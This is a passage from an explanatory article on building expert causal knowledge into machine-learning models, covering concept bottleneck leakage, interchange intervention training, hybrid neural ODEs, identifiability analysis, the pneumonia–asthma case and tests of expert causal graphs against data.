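Here Ĉ is the model's value for a concept, C is the true value, Y is the target, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that passes on a probability of inflammation could also encode whether a patient was treated, for example by using 0.81 for treated patients and 0.83 for untreated ones. Training the concepts separately from the target and rounding their values to 0 or 1 prevents this.

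Some models have a deliberate bypass, or side channel, because few lists of concepts contain everything that matters. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write such models as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

where c stands for the concepts, z for the side channel, and the sum runs over their possible values. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. (For a score of 60% on 1,000 cases, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%.)

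Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which made the side channel unnecessary. Debot and Marra then penalized any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. Models with a flexible rule for combining concepts learned to add accurately without the side channel. Models with a linear rule could not, because some relations, such as "exactly one of these two is true", are not weighted sums. A model may therefore need a side channel because its rule is too simple, even if no concept is missing.

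C²BM's weights act much like a side channel, so an engineer could test them similarly, by giving every patient the same average weights and counting how many predictions change.

A model can link concepts without causing leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between cases before training, which removes any information they carry about the target. It introduces a model that represents dependencies between concepts, and this model showed no sign of leakage, while another type of concept model leaked strongly. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a side channel was active mainly for items the concepts could not separate, such as shirts and T-shirts, and hardly at all for trousers.

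Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, remove the variable weights. Their model has one table of probabilities for each concept given its causes, the same for every input, and calculates the effect of an intervention exactly from these tables. Since this calculation ignores the rest of the input, they combine it with a neural network's estimate:

p(a) ∝ p_network(a)^(1−α) × p_graph(a)^α

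Here a is a set of concept values, and α is the weight given to the graph. For example, if the network gives bronchitis a probability of 90%, the graph gives it 30%, and α is 0.9, the combined probability is 37%.

On ordinary test data, this model and C²BM performed about equally well on most datasets. Chen and Zhao's model did better when they turned the test images upside down, which ruined the network's concept predictions. After one correction on a digit-addition task, its accuracy was 23% above that of the next best model. Much of this advantage may come from α, which they set to 0.9 for such tests. Accuracy on upside-down images kept rising as α increased, so simply ignoring the network helped. The method also requires a correct graph, no hidden common causes and a complete set of concepts.

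### Training on interchange interventions

An expert whose model can be run as a program can use it to train the inside of a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their method interchange intervention training. The researcher first decides which neurons should represent a variable V of the expert model, such as the carry in addition. Training then repeats four steps:

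1. Choose a base input b and a source input s.
2. Run the expert model on b, with V set to its value on s.
3. Run the network on b, with the chosen neurons set to their values on s.
4. Adjust the network to bring its output closer to the expert model's.

The loss is

Σ over b and s of L(expert output for b with V from s, network output for b with neurons from s)

where L is any standard measure of error. Unlike in distributed alignment search, the alignment map is fixed and the network changes.

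Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means true, and the network is right for all four inputs. The researcher wants h₁ to represent p and h₂ to represent q. Suppose only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source. Swapping in h₁ from the source should make both true and the output positive, but the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05. The network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training step on this case, the output rises to 0.13, all 32 swaps succeed, and the network's answers without swaps stay the same.

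If the loss is zero for every ordered pair of possible inputs, the expert model is a causal abstraction of the network for the chosen variable and neurons. The converse is false. In the example, every swap succeeds after training, but the loss is still above zero because the loss also depends on how confident the network is in its answers.

The guarantee applies only to the pairs of sums included in the loss. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and so about 65.6 million ordered pairs of sums, and training normally uses only a sample of them. *PLOT* (2026) likewise notes that a high accuracy score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction. The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time. A researcher who wants the network to respond correctly when two variables change together has to train and test that as well.

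Zero loss also does not show that the expert is right. The expert model supplies the target answers for swaps, since no real patient has one person's blood tests and another's inflammation. Data can therefore contradict the expert only when the base and source are the same. The swap then changes nothing, so the network's ordinary prediction must equal the expert's. If that prediction is wrong for real patients, the network cannot fit both the expert model and the data. But if the physician has reversed an arrow without changing her predictions, the network can learn her mistake and still fit the data perfectly.

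Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training on images, navigation instructions and logical relations between sentences. In the image task, one handwritten digit determines which of three others is the answer. The method did better than the alternatives on all three tasks, including on new combinations of familiar elements. Networks trained this way also matched the expert models more closely in swaps. The improvement on new combinations is more independent evidence than the swap score, which measures almost exactly what the training rewarded.

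*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a related danger for distributed alignment search: "An intervention that is trained to produce an output can create that output." Training the network avoids searching for a map that might join unrelated directions, as with parasite features. But some swaps put the network in a state that no input produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5 in the example above, so part of the training shapes behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

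The method also needs more from the expert than a causal graph or a list of signs, because neither can provide the correct output for a swap. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a handwritten causal model, but without one the researcher has no expert's mechanism to impose.

### Adding a network to the expert's equations

A hybrid model joins an expert's equations to a learned component. Suppose a pharmacologist believes that a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to its amount x. She knows that something else also affects x, so an engineer adds a neural network g to learn the rest:

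dx/dt = −kx + g(x)

Now take any other rate k′ and let g′(x) = g(x) + (k′ − k)x. Then

−k′x + g′(x) = −kx + g(x)

The two versions predict the same path from every starting point. Suppose the true k is 0.5 per hour and a drip adds one unit of the drug per hour, so that g(x) = 1. A model with k = 2 and g(x) = 1 + 1.5x fits just as well. So does one with k = −1 and g(x) = 1 − 1.5x, in which the "decay" term makes the amount of drug increase. More measurements of x would not distinguish these models, and the fitted k may depend almost entirely on where training started.

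An early hybrid model avoided this problem by keeping the network out of the expert's equations. Qian and colleagues joined their dexamethasone equations to two networks in 2021:

change in expert variables = expert equations(expert variables, treatment)

change in extra variables = network 1(extra variables, expert variables, treatment)

measurements = network 2(expert variables, extra variables, treatment) + noise

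Training rewards accurate predictions of the measurements and keeps each patient's estimated starting state close to a prior based on pharmacological knowledge. The researchers tested the model on intensive-care records of COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands, predicting 27 measurements over the next 24 hours. With 1,000 training patients, its error was 0.511, compared with 0.713 for the expert equations with a learned link to the measurements, 0.650 for a purely learned differential equation, and 0.599 for the best of the other methods. With 100 patients, the differences were too small to mean much, given the variation in the results.

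The expert's knowledge therefore improved the forecasts, but this does not show that the expert variables had their intended meaning. Network 2 can use the "immune response" in any way that improves the forecasts, or barely use it. The hospital records did not contain the true immune response, so nobody could check whether the variable matched it. This uncertainty could affect treatment. In one untreated patient, a blood marker of inflammation peaked about 100 hours after admission, when a doctor might have started dexamethasone, but the model estimated that the immune response would decline without the drug.

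### Restricting the learned part

If the network does appear in the expert's equation, the engineer can penalise it for being large, so that the expert's term explains as much as possible:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of g(x)²

The penalty selects one k, but not necessarily the right one. In the drip example, suppose the data cover amounts from 0 to 2 evenly. The true version has g(x) = 1, so the average of g² is 1. The version with k = −0.25 and g(x) = 1 − 0.75x makes identical predictions, and its average is only 0.25. The penalty therefore favours a decay rate with the wrong sign. In general, among versions that fit perfectly, it selects

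k − (average of x·g(x)) / (average of x²)

where k and g are the true ones. This equals the true k only if the average of x·g(x) is zero, which the engineer usually has no way to know in advance.

Knowledge about the form of g is more useful. If the pharmacologist knows that the drip is steady, g must be constant, and the data then determine k. She could also measure k in a separate experiment and fix its value.

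Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, restrict the form in this way for nerve cells. The voltage V across a cell's membrane depends on currents through several kinds of channel. If biologists understand all but one of these, the model is

C dV/dt = known currents + unknown current

unknown current = ḡ nᵖ (V − E)

dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τ(V)

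Here n is how far the channel's gates are open, n∞ is the level at which n settles, and τ is how long this takes. C, ḡ, p and E are constants. The neural network supplies only the two curves n∞(V) and τ(V), which biologists can compare with laboratory measurements.

Beck and colleagues simulated a neuron, removed its potassium channel from the model and trained the network on a single voltage recording. The learned curves closely matched the true ones, except at voltages the neuron rarely reached. The model also predicted the response to input currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes, although the training recording used only a 15-picoampere current. This is strong evidence that the network had learned the channel's behaviour, at least in a simulation where the rest of the model was correct.

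They then introduced random errors of about 5% into the known channels. Half of 20 training runs still matched the voltage to within 2 millivolts, compared with 85% of runs without such errors. Beck and colleagues see it as an advantage that the learned part can absorb mistakes in the known part. But a biologist who wants to know about the potassium channel faces the problem of k and g again, because if the known currents are wrong and the total is right, the learned current must contain the opposite error.

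A channel with two kinds of gate adds another ambiguity. The sodium current depends on m³h, so doubling h and dividing m by 1.26 leaves it unchanged. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that voltage data alone cannot fully identify such gates, though in their simulation the learned sodium curves were also close to the true ones.

In another use of the method, a learned current replaces most of a detailed neuron model with 154 compartments. The reduced model runs up to ten times faster, but its hidden variables only summarise the influence of the missing compartments, and the researchers make no claim about mechanism for this use.

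### Checking what the data determine

Identifiability analysis can reveal such problems by checking how small changes in the parameters affect the predictions, as Shetty and Braga-Neto did for simulated physical laws. In the drip example, let g(x) = a + bx. Raising k by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering b by 0.1, so only the difference b − k can be estimated. The Fisher information matrix combines the sensitivities of the predictions to each parameter. Its inverse gives approximate confidence intervals, and if it has no inverse, the data leave some combination of parameters undetermined.

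Researchers usually apply this analysis only to the expert's parameters. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, also apply it to the network's weights. They fit several small networks and choose one based on its accuracy, size and the width of its confidence intervals.

One test simulates an epidemic in which the transmission rate changes over time. The expert's equations describe how people become infected and recover, and a network learns the transmission rate from the number of infected people. A conventional hybrid model with 34 parameters predicted the epidemic with errors of at most 1.10%, but its transmission rate was off by 20.35%. The model chosen by the new method had 8 parameters, and its transmission rate was off by 0.16%. A health official who used the conventional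 model to judge whether a lockdown had reduced transmission could reach the wrong conclusion, even though the model predicted the epidemic accurately.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. The conventional method did not recover the transmission rate as well even with a network of the same small size, so differences in fitting probably matter too. All the tests used simulated data.

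The choice of experiments mattered even more for the confidence intervals:

| Data for the small model | Widest confidence interval |
|---|---|
| One outbreak, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One outbreak over a longer period, 80 measurements | 474% |
| Two outbreaks with different starting conditions, 40 measurements each | 17% |

Judging by the equations, a second outbreak helps because it can separate the effects of transmission and recovery. The number of infected people grows at the rate βS/N − γ, where β is the transmission rate, S/N is the share of people still susceptible and γ is the recovery rate. If γ is also unknown, a higher β can offset a higher γ throughout a single outbreak. In an outbreak with a different share of susceptible people, the same two increases would no longer cancel out.

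Narrow intervals are still conditional on the model. If the expert's equations omit an important process, the parameter estimates may all be precise and still be wrong.

### What remains to be tested

After building a mechanism into the network, the engineer has to find out whether the network relies on it, whether the data determine its details, and whether the real system works that way.

| What the engineer built in | Test | Warning sign |
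|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Retrain with a deliberately wrong graph | Accuracy stays the same |
| Causal graph | Set concepts to values the patient does not have | Predictions hardly change, or change by the wrong amount |
| Responses to swaps | Swap variables on new inputs, singly and together | The network no longer matches the expert model |
| Differential equations | Fix k at several values and retrain g each time | Every value fits equally well |
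| Any of these | Intervene on the real system | The expert's mechanism predicts the wrong result |

Testing a network with wrong concept values is useful because its output should change little if it bypasses its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models with less unwanted information in their concepts improved more when given correct values and worsened more when given incorrect ones. The paper treats this as a measure of responsiveness, not as direct proof that the concepts contain no unwanted information.

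Only an experiment on the real system can test both the expert's model and the network. In the drip example, the amount of drug in the blood settles at 2 units, as every version of the model predicts. If a nurse then stops the drip, only the pharmacologist's term −kx should remain. After one hour, 1.2 units would be left if k is 0.5, and 0.3 if k is 2. A k of −1 would imply an impossible rise to 5.4 units. One blood test would therefore distinguish versions of the model that no amount of data from patients on the drip could separate.

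## When the learned dependency and the expert disagree

Hospitals often cannot run the experiment that would settle a disagreement between a model and an expert. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a case from the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

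Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when researchers asked doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

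The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

### A correct description can be a harmful guide

Some invented numbers show how the rule could be both true and dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people with pneumonia come to a hospital with room for 1,800 in intensive care. The patients differ only in whether they have asthma.

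| | Patients | In intensive care | Risk of death in intensive care | Risk of death with ordinary care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 900 | 5% | 20% | 65 |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 4% | 12% | 1,008 |

In the records, 6.5% of patients with asthma die, compared with 11.2% of the others. A model that predicts these figures is correct, and an insurer could use it to forecast deaths as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. Yet asthma raises the risk of death at both levels of care.

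Suppose the hospital gives all 1,800 places to patients without asthma because their predicted risk is higher. Deaths in that group fall from 1,008 to 936, but deaths among patients with asthma rise from 65 to 200, so 63 more people die in total.

To allocate the places well, the hospital needs to know how much intensive care lowers each patient's risk of death. It lowers the risk by 15 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 for those without. Knowing that asthma is dangerous is not quite enough, because another illness might raise the risk just as much but not respond to treatment, so intensive care would do little good.

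Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature of the patient and a few terms for pairs of features:

log odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can inspect each curve separately. The model predicted deaths slightly better than the other methods compared, and it again associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

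They suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither recovers the true effect. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors do not believe, and redrawing it requires someone to supply the size of the increase. Other features, such as wheezing, may also reflect part of the same pattern. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana argues that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. The original is a good model for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment.

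The doctors' explanation is convincing, but we cannot confirm it from the model, because its 46 features do not include the care each patient received. A researcher with that information could compare patients with and without asthma who had the same care, but would also have to match them on how ill they were when they arrived. Patients without asthma probably reach intensive care only when they are very ill, so asthma could look protective among intensive care patients even if it is harmful.

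### Four explanations for a mismatch

A model and an expert can disagree because they describe different things. In the asthma example, the model describes an association under current care, while the doctors describe what asthma does to a patient. A disagreement can have three other explanations, each of which needs a different test.

| Explanation | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The variables are misaligned | Checking how staff recorded a value, or changing the expert's concept, reveals that the model's variable means something else |
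| The model is wrong | The pattern disappears in new data, or when a researcher uses a method with different assumptions |
| One describes an association and the other an effect | The pattern persists in new data but disappears or reverses when an intervention sets the cause |
| The expert is wrong | The pattern persists under intervention, with the variables correctly aligned |

It makes sense to check the variables first, because this takes little effort and the other tests mean little without it. In the pneumonia data, for example, blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is recorded as 0 if nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. A level above 30 can be a sign of serious illness. The model predicts a low risk for patients with a 0, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. A specialist who read the 0 as an extremely low level would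 be disputing something the model had not learned. The records also show a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients and contain no values between 40 and 120, so the model's curve over that range is not based on any data.

The predicted risk of death falls above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is an error, because the data include few patients over 95, but they mention that people who reach such an age may be unusually resilient. Data on more patients over 100 would help to decide between these explanations. In his 2022 talk, Caruana shows a repair that prevents the predicted risk from falling with age. This repair would be a mistake if the very old really are more resilient.

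More data from patients treated in the same way would only make the association in the asthma rule more certain. A trial that randomly assigned patients to intensive or ordinary care would measure the benefit of treatment in each group, but Caruana points out that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical.

Model errors are sometimes obvious to an expert. In *Interactive Causal Structure Discovery in Earth System Sciences* (2021), Melkas, Savvides and colleagues ran several algorithms on measurements from a forest in Finland, including sunlight, air temperature and the exchange of carbon dioxide. The algorithms produced different graphs from the same data, so not all of them could be right. In one graph, warm air caused strong sunlight. An expert can reject that arrow without an experiment, but few disagreements are this easy to resolve.

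### How far experts agree

Whether to suspect the expert depends partly on how reliable expert models generally are. One way to check is to ask several people about the same problem. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, gave 20 participants written descriptions of the eight variables in "Asia", the small lung disease model mentioned earlier. They rated possible causal relations between pairs of variables without seeing the published graph.

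Some participants gave extreme scores to almost every pair, while others were confident about some pairs and unsure about the rest. Participants largely agreed on some pairs and disagreed widely on others. The published plots show the absolute size of each score, which indicates how confident people were, not how often they were right. Lin and colleagues warn that a confident person may be wrong. They also distinguish accuracy from coverage, since a lung specialist might be right whenever she has an opinion but have none on whether travel exposes a patient to tuberculosis.

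In larger problems, experts face the further difficulty of choosing the variables before they can draw any arrows. *A meta-model of low back pain to examine collective expert knowledge* draws on 29 of the 38 specialists invited, including 12 experts in physical or exercise therapy, seven basic scientists, four chiropractors and two surgeons. Each listed the factors that matter in back pain, drew the connections between them, and weighted each connection from −1 to 1. Merging similar terms left 147 factors, according to an earlier version of the study. That allows 21,462 possible arrows. When a specialist leaves out a factor or an arrow, the omission may mean either "no effect" or "don't know".

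*Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* concludes that knowledge of a field is rarely enough to determine a whole causal graph, and that a graph with every known risk factor for back pain would be too complicated to be useful.

Experts agree more easily on some problems than others. In *Urinary tract infections in children*, specialists from fields including emergency medicine, microbiology and kidney disease agreed on many of the graph's arrows with little controversy, because the events were often visible and happened in a clear order. But they were responding to a core team's first draft. People who correct a draft together are likely to agree more than people who each draw their own graph, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the graph is right.

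An expert may also know something true that is hard to show in a causal graph. Didelez (2025), in *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk*, observes that experts often know that one thing causes another but not whether the effect is direct. Whether it is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph, and earlier studies may have used different ones. A physician who knows only that a drug reduced lung damage in trials might draw an arrow straight from the drug to lung damage, and would then seem to disagree with a learned graph in which the whole effect passes through inflammation.

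### Comparing expert graphs with learned ones

*Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) compares expert-built causal graphs with those learned from data, using Metropolit Study data on Danish men from 1953 to 2017. Two experts built models from theory and earlier research. Researchers then ran a version of the PC algorithm that uses the variables' time order.

The algorithm found some but not all of the experts' causal relations. It did best on direct links that the experts were very confident about. It also proposed links that the experts had left out, most of which were judged plausible in a later assessment.

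The match on confident links is the more persuasive result, because the experts' confidence came from theory and earlier studies, while the algorithm used the men's data. It suggests that confidence is informative, at least for specialists in their own field. But the match could partly reflect effect size, since strong effects are easier for both experts and algorithms to detect.

Asking experts whether a learned link is plausible is a weaker test, because an expert can easily think of a reason for an arrow from education to later health, and might do the same for an arrow drawn at random. A better assessment would mix the algorithm's links with random ones and ask experts to rate them without knowing which were which.

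### Testing an expert's graph against data

Ordinary records can also contradict an expert's graph. If the graph is right and includes every common cause, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. A researcher can list these independences and test them. The physician's chain implies only one, that treatment and damage are independent given inflammation.

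It is hard to know how many failures to accept. A test with a 5% significance level should wrongly reject about one true independence in 20, but in practice the rate can be much higher. Even if every arrow is correct, an unmeasured common cause can create associations that the graph does not predict. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023), Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues therefore compare the expert's graph with random versions of itself:

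1. Count the independences that the graph implies and the data violate.
2. Keep the pattern of arrows but shuffle the variables' names, and count the violations again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Calculate p, the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the expert's.

Eulig and colleagues call the graph falsified if p is above a chosen threshold, such as 5%, because the expert has then done no better than someone who assigned the names at random. If p is below the threshold, they call the graph "corroborated (but not verified)".

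They first check whether the graph's implications are distinctive enough for the test to work. The physician's chain is too simple for this. Its three variables can go in six orders, and the two with inflammation in the middle imply the same single independence. A third of all shuffled graphs would therefore do as well as hers however much data she had, so her chain can neither pass nor fail at the 5% level. The larger graphs in the table below do have distinctive implications.

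| Data | Consensus graph | Independences violated | Shuffled graphs that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein network, 853 cells | 11 variables, 19 arrows | 8% | 3% |
| Fuel consumption, 398 car models | 6 variables, 9 arrows | 50% | Under 1% |
| Cloud computing system, 432 observations | 39 variables, 40 arrows | 22% | Under 1% |

All three graphs pass, even though the data contradict half the independences implied by the graph for cars. A pass therefore means that the graph contains real information about the data, but the graph may still contain many mistakes. To measure how many, Eulig and colleagues added errors to correct graphs. On the three real datasets, graphs typically failed once the number of errors reached half the number of arrows. In simulations, they failed in every setting only when there were 1.5 times as many errors as arrows.

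Two of three discovery algorithms failed the test, producing graphs of the protein network that were no better than shuffled ones.

The test also cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, so it leaves the direction of some arrows unchecked. Didelez stresses that beating random graphs is evidence of statistical fit, not causation, and that evidence of causation requires interventions or something similar, such as a change in circumstances. To check a whole graph this way, a researcher would have to intervene on many of its variables.

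A graph can fail a test even when every arrow in it is right. Engineers drew the cloud computing graph by assuming that if one service calls another, delays in the second cause delays in the first. If the data contradict the graph, the engineers may have missed a shared cause, such as a busy network. They can use the list of violated independences to decide where to look.

### Whose model should yield?

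Researchers disagree about what to do when such tests are inconclusive. Some require the learned model to agree with the expert's. They forbid arrows she rejects, build in those she insists on, or edit the learned model until it matches her view, as with the asthma term. One reason, which Tench and Demeester (2026) give in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, is that real data often violate the assumptions of discovery algorithms, which forces practitioners to rely on experts.

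Others treat the expert's model as a hypothesis that the data may correct. In *Data-Driven Model Building for Life Course Epidemiology*, Petersen, Osler and Ekstrøm object that researchers who specify their model in advance are mostly limited to examining ideas they already have, which could lead to confirmation bias. Lin and colleagues add that turning expert knowledge into fixed rules hides uncertainty and disagreement. For example, a rule that forbids an arrow doesn't show whether it is based on one specialist's hunch or on agreement across a whole field.

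Melkas and colleagues take a position between these two. They treat the expert's knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible graph before she sees the data, and look for the graph θ that maximises

p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Suppose a forest scientist thinks it 99 times as likely that sunlight warms the air as the reverse. If the data are 20 times as probable under the reverse, she should still favour her own view by about 5 to 1. If they are 1,000 times as probable, she should change her mind. Requiring the graph to follow her view gives the reverse a probability of zero, so no data could change the answer. If the data are equally probable under both graphs, as they can be when the graphs are Markov equivalent, her prior alone determines which one she favours, however much data she collects.

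Few people can state a probability for every graph, since even four variables allow 543 of them. Melkas and colleagues instead show the expert several learned graphs and let her add, remove or reverse arrows, while the program displays how each change would affect the fit. The method assumes that she weighs her knowledge against the data rationally. A stubborn expert could redraw the graph she already believed in, although the program would record her changes and how much they worsened the fit.

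An unreliable expert can still be useful. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) examines how algorithms can safely use experts' guesses when some of the guesses are wrong. Adding the guesses to the standard PC algorithm improved its performance by at most 5%, while an algorithm redesigned around them improved by up to 30% when the experts were accurate.

A procedure that considers both sides can still favour one of them. *CAUSALRLSTACK*, a study of HIV testing, chose between an expert's graph and a learned one on the basis of stability, simplicity and clinical relevance. But it also used the expert's graph as a reference, to keep the final result consistent with established knowledge of HIV. If that knowledge were wrong, this procedure would tend to preserve the error.

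The case for letting data correct experts would be stronger with clear examples of it happening. The life-course study comes close because it identified plausible links that specialists had left out, but adding a link is easier than giving up a belief. In the pneumonia project, the learned rule changed what the researchers thought they could safely do with the data, while the doctors went on believing that asthma was dangerous. The experts did not reverse the direction or sign of a causal link because of a model in either case.

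The right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a hospital follows the model on asthma and the doctors are right, patients may die at home. Wrongly following the doctors would give some patients care they did not need. That can also do harm, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, but probably less. A hospital deciding whom to admit can therefore reasonably require the model to follow the doctors, while researchers using the same records treat the doctors' view as a hypothesis.

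An analyst may not have to choose between the model and the expert. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) proposes drawing each side's position as a separate graph and reporting what follows from each. Economists, for example, have argued for decades about whether to adjust for occupation when they estimate how much union membership raises wages. They should adjust if occupation affects both pay and who joins a union, but if joining a union changes which jobs people get, adjusting removes part of the effect they want to measure. The analyst would publish both estimates instead of an average, include the least favourable graph that someone could reasonably defend, and ideally register all the graphs before seeing the results. If every graph leads to the same decision, the dispute doesn't have to be resolved yet. Otherwise, the arrows on which the graphs differ are the ones to test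 first.
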